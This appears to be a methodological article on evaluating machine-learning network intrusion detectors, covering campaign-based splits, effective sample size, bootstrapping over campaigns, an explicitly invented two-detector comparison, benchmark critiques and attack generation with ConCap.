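1. Count the packets in a sliding ten-second window.
2. On clean traffic, find the range that contains the middle half of the counts.
3. Extend that range at each end by 1.5 times its width.
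4. Flag the traffic whenever the count falls outside the extended range.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the packet-counting rule detected 99.6% of the attack packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%. Benign traffic also seemed to stop when the attack began, which suggests a fault in the recording. Arp and colleagues argue that this recording can't justify a complex detector. They don't claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network.

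In step 9, the detector processes live traffic and logs its alarms, but no person or system acts on them. Analysts check the alarms to count the false ones, while colleagues stage attacks against agreed machines to measure recall. The trial should last long enough to include rare benign events such as a month-end backup.

### Changing one condition at a time

If a team changes the split, the model settings and the threshold together and F1 falls, it can't tell which change caused the fall. The team can avoid this by starting with a reference run, in which it trains one model on audited labels, tests it on held-out campaigns, and sets the threshold by a fixed rule. Each later test changes one condition of the reference run and keeps the others the same. Using the same random seeds throughout removes another source of difference.

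Some tests need a control because they change more than one thing. Holding out an attack family, for example, also makes the training set smaller. Suppose a family has four campaigns and the team reserves one for testing. In the unseen-family test, the team removes the other three from training. In the control, it keeps those three and removes an equal number of flows from other families. If the model misses the reserved campaign only in the unseen-family test, the cause is the missing family, not the smaller training set.

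The combined effect of two changes may differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Campos's results, for example, most of the gap between a random split and held-out campaigns depended on errors in the original CIC-IDS2017. A team that suspects both leakage and wrong labels should therefore test each split with both the original and the corrected labels.

Evaluators should report recall and the false positive rate as well as F1 for each run, because F1 alone would have hidden the leakage in Roy and Minu's experiment.

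The test on another network can't change just one thing at a time, because the machines, users and attacks all differ. The team can still isolate the threshold's effect by running the test twice, first with the old threshold and then with one reset on the new network's benign traffic. If recall stays low at the same false positive rate, resetting the threshold isn't enough.

### Counting campaigns instead of flows

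Campos counts 1,263,933 DDoS flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but they come from only three runs. A detector tends to catch or miss similar flows together, so the usual formula for independent samples gives a margin of error that is far too small. If a detector caught 90% of these flows, the formula would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 percentage points.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

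effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of flows, m is the number in each campaign, and ρ is the correlation between results for two flows from the same campaign. Flows are independent when ρ is 0, while a ρ of 1 means the detector catches either every flow in a campaign or none of them. With three equal campaigns and a ρ of only 0.1, the 1.26 million flows provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 11 points. Recording more flows from the same three campaigns would hardly reduce that margin.

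A simpler test is to count the attack campaigns a detector finds. If it finds three out of three, then at 95% confidence its long-run detection rate could still be as low as 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Finding 14 out of 14 raises that lower limit to 81%, and showing a rate of at least 95% would require finding 59 out of 59. These limits hold only if the test campaigns are a random sample of those the network will face, and benchmark campaigns are not.

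Training a detector with several random seeds measures how much its results depend on random choices in training, such as a neural network's starting weights. Two seeds can produce different detectors from the same data. Moczkodan and Ragab used three seeds, treated differences within one standard deviation as ties, and called their intervals indicative because three seeds are so few. Nkashama and colleagues used a new data split and a new seed for each of their 20 runs, so the spread in their results includes variation from both.

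Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend several runs and a significance test, such as a t-test, to compare detectors. However, runs on one dataset reuse the same campaigns. With enough seeds, a test could find a significant difference between two detectors on three campaigns, and that difference might disappear on a fourth. A team can account for both campaigns and seeds as follows:

1. For each held-out campaign, train both detectors with ten seeds.
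2. Average each detector's recall over the seeds, which gives one result per campaign.
3. Subtract one detector's result from the other's for each campaign.
4. Draw campaigns at random with replacement, as many as there are in the data, and average their differences.
5. Repeat the draw several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling three attack campaigns with replacement gives only ten distinct samples, so it is better to list the three results. The report should also include the spread between training seeds, since the operator will deploy one trained model, not the average of ten. For false alarms, the team can resample whole days of benign traffic with replacement.

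### An invented comparison of two detectors

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company's link carries 2 million benign flows a day, and its staff can check 200 false alarms a day, so the highest acceptable false positive rate is 1 in 10,000. The company is choosing between two supervised classifiers, A and B.

In the laboratory tests, attacks make up 20% of the test flows, and the threshold always gives a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The reference run holds out whole campaigns, and each of the other laboratory tests changes one part of it. In the 30-day live trial, the team stages 12 campaigns and counts a campaign as missed if the detector flags fewer than ten of that campaign's flows in the first five minutes.

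| Test | Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | F1 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Reference run, campaigns held out | F1 | 0.823 | 0.947 |
| A fifth of training campaigns labelled benign | F1 | 0.709 | 0.919 |
| One attack family absent from training, average | F1 | 0.461 | 0.709 |
| Second network, threshold reset | F1 | 0.518 | 0.750 |
| Live trial | Campaigns missed, of 12 | 7 | 3 |
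| Live trial | False alarms per day | 900 | 260 |

In the reference run, A misses 30% of attack flows and B misses 10%, yet a paper that reported only the random split would recommend A. Wrong labels lower A's F1 by another 0.114, and the team can attribute that drop to the labels because nothing else changed. It can't explain the drop on the second network as precisely.

Neither detector is ready to deploy. The team set both thresholds on the previous month's benign traffic to allow 200 false alarms a day, but both detectors exceeded that limit in the trial. Raising B's threshold would bring it within the limit but might make it miss more campaigns, so the team would need to test it again on newly staged attacks.

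The live evidence for B is also weaker than it looks. Suppose A missed the three campaigns that B missed, plus four more. The detectors then disagree on only four campaigns, and if they were equally good, all four disagreements would still favour the same detector one time in eight. The difference in false alarms would be more convincing if A raised more than B on nearly every day of the trial. Choosing B for further testing is reasonable, but 12 campaigns are too few to show which detector misses fewer attacks.

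### What published guidelines add

Earlier guidelines support most of the nine steps. Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels, choosing thresholds on separate data, trying simple baselines, relating false alarms to the proportion of attacks, and testing in real conditions where possible. They also insist on keeping flows with uncertain labels in the test set, because removing them makes the test easier than the conditions the operator will face.

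"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in every paper. In 73% of the papers, training used at least some information that would not be available in practice. Only four of the papers were about network intrusion detection, so these figures describe security research in general. Among the 49 authors who answered the accompanying survey, 92% agreed that security papers often rely on laboratory tests alone.

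Arp and colleagues also call for tests against an attacker who knows how the detector works and adapts to it, which none of the nine steps includes. Staged attacks with ordinary tools don't show whether an attacker could escape detection by padding packets or slowing down, and accidental contamination differs from traffic that an attacker plants to mislead training. An operator who expects determined attackers needs a separate test in which the testers know the features and try to evade the detector.

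Hardware is another omission. Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK*, argue that research papers often neglect factors that determine a detector's practical value. In their "pragmatic assessment", they tested existing methods in hundreds of configurations, in several adversarial scenarios and on four hardware platforms. They also ran a study with security practitioners to check their claims.

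Speed affects recall because a detector that can't keep up has to skip flows or fall behind. Husák and colleagues want researchers to report how many packets, flows or bytes a detector can process per second on ordinary hardware. The time it takes to process a saved dataset gives only a rough estimate of that rate. For a DDoS detector, the speed test should include a flood, when the flow rate is highest and the detector matters most.

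More recent guidelines focus on how data is split into training and test sets. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* advises choosing a split that matches the deployment question, and notes that a random split tests only whether the model can separate the classes. It calls fitting the preprocessing on the whole dataset the most common defect in detection research. Bouke and colleagues avoid that defect by fitting every scaling step on training data alone. They acknowledge that their random splits can still put traffic from the same campaign in both sets, and recommend separating the sets by host and session in future work.

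El Mahdaouy and colleagues call for time-ordered splits, while Campos accepts splits by time or by group. If a dataset has enough campaigns, a team can split by both, training on the earlier campaigns and testing on whole later ones. With few campaigns, testing on each one in turn and training on the rest makes better use of the data, although the model then sometimes trains on attacks that happened after those in the test.

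### The case for public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are still useful in this plan because their attacks are known, so researchers can measure recall, which is hard to do on live traffic. Researchers can also test dangerous attacks repeatedly without putting anyone's network at risk.

Goldschmidt and Chudá consider outdated traffic a key weakness of public data, but they accept that fair comparison requires fixed datasets. Nobody can record exactly the same packets twice, even in identical environments, so two teams that each record their own traffic can't tell whether a difference in F1 comes from the detector or the data. Many benchmarks lack an official training and test split, which makes comparisons less fair even when teams use the same dataset. Publishers could fix this by releasing a list of campaigns and a standard way to hold them out.

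Public data also lets other people find mistakes. Researchers found the unlabelled port scan in CIC-IDS2017 because they had the packet captures. The same error in a company's private dataset might have gone unnoticed for years.

The strongest objection to reusing a benchmark is that researchers gradually fit their methods to it. Even if each team keeps its own test data separate, it reads papers about what worked on the same flows. Arp and colleagues therefore recommend adding experiments on more recent data. A benchmark can still be a quick way to screen out weak detectors. A detector that misses most held-out campaigns under favourable conditions is probably not worth a live trial.

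### Private data and missing campaign records

Real traffic would make steps 7 to 9 more informative, but confidentiality keeps most of it private. Only about one in five of the public datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed contains real traffic. They also found that researchers prefer to collect their own data and seldom publish it, so outsiders can't audit the labels or repeat the test. A team with private traffic can at least run the same procedure on a public benchmark, publish the code, and report how many campaigns and days each private result covers.

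Many public datasets lack campaign records, so engineers may have to reconstruct the campaigns. They can roughly check the reconstruction by repeating the test with broader groups, such as whole days. If the score falls sharply, the narrower groups may have leaked information between the training and test sets, although broader groups can also remove a whole tool or attack type from training.

A test can also hold out whole capture files. Of the 126 attack captures in Roy and Minu's data, 108 also contain benign traffic, so this split separates benign sessions as well as attacks. Campos suggests that a dataset with too little information for a split by group or time may be unsuitable for rigorous evaluation, and advises against weakening the test to fit it.

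### Generating new attack traffic

Engineers can fill some gaps by generating attacks. With ConCap, the tool from Verkerken and colleagues, another team can rerun an attack from its configuration file without downloading a dataset such as CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which is more than 400 gigabytes. An engineer can also change only the delay or packet loss, which helps explain a fall in recall.

Verkerken and colleagues checked whether detectors classify generated attacks the same way as recorded ones. They trained five kinds of classifier on SSH password guessing from one source and tested them on the same attack from another. The benign traffic came from the corrected CIC datasets or from a real smart-home network with about 50 active devices.

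| Source of benign and recorded attack traffic | Trained on recorded attacks, recall on ConCap's | Trained on ConCap's attacks, recall on recorded ones |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 87–100% | 98–100% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, corrected | 86–91% | 98–100% |
| Smart home | 89–100% | over 99.9% |

The false positive rate was below 0.1% throughout. These results support using ConCap for this attack, but every version used the same password-guessing tool with default settings. The results don't show that ConCap reproduces other attacks equally well, and Verkerken and colleagues don't claim they generalise.

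They then used ConCap to test detectors on attacks absent from training. They trained the same five kinds of classifier on all the attacks in each corrected CIC dataset, then tested them on traffic generated from three software exploits published in 2024. Average recall was always below 60% and mostly below 25%. This is good evidence that these detectors can miss new attacks. The test traffic included 6,720 flows under more than 320 combinations of network conditions, but three exploits are too few to estimate reliably how often the detectors would miss new attacks.

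ConCap mainly supplies attacks, so the benign traffic usually has to come from another network, although Goldschmidt and Chudá advise against mixing sources unless necessary. Even an already trained detector could flag generated attacks only because their timing is unfamiliar. To check for this, as with a re-recorded attack, engineers can generate ordinary activity, such as a file download or a database query, under the same network conditions and see whether the detector flags that too.
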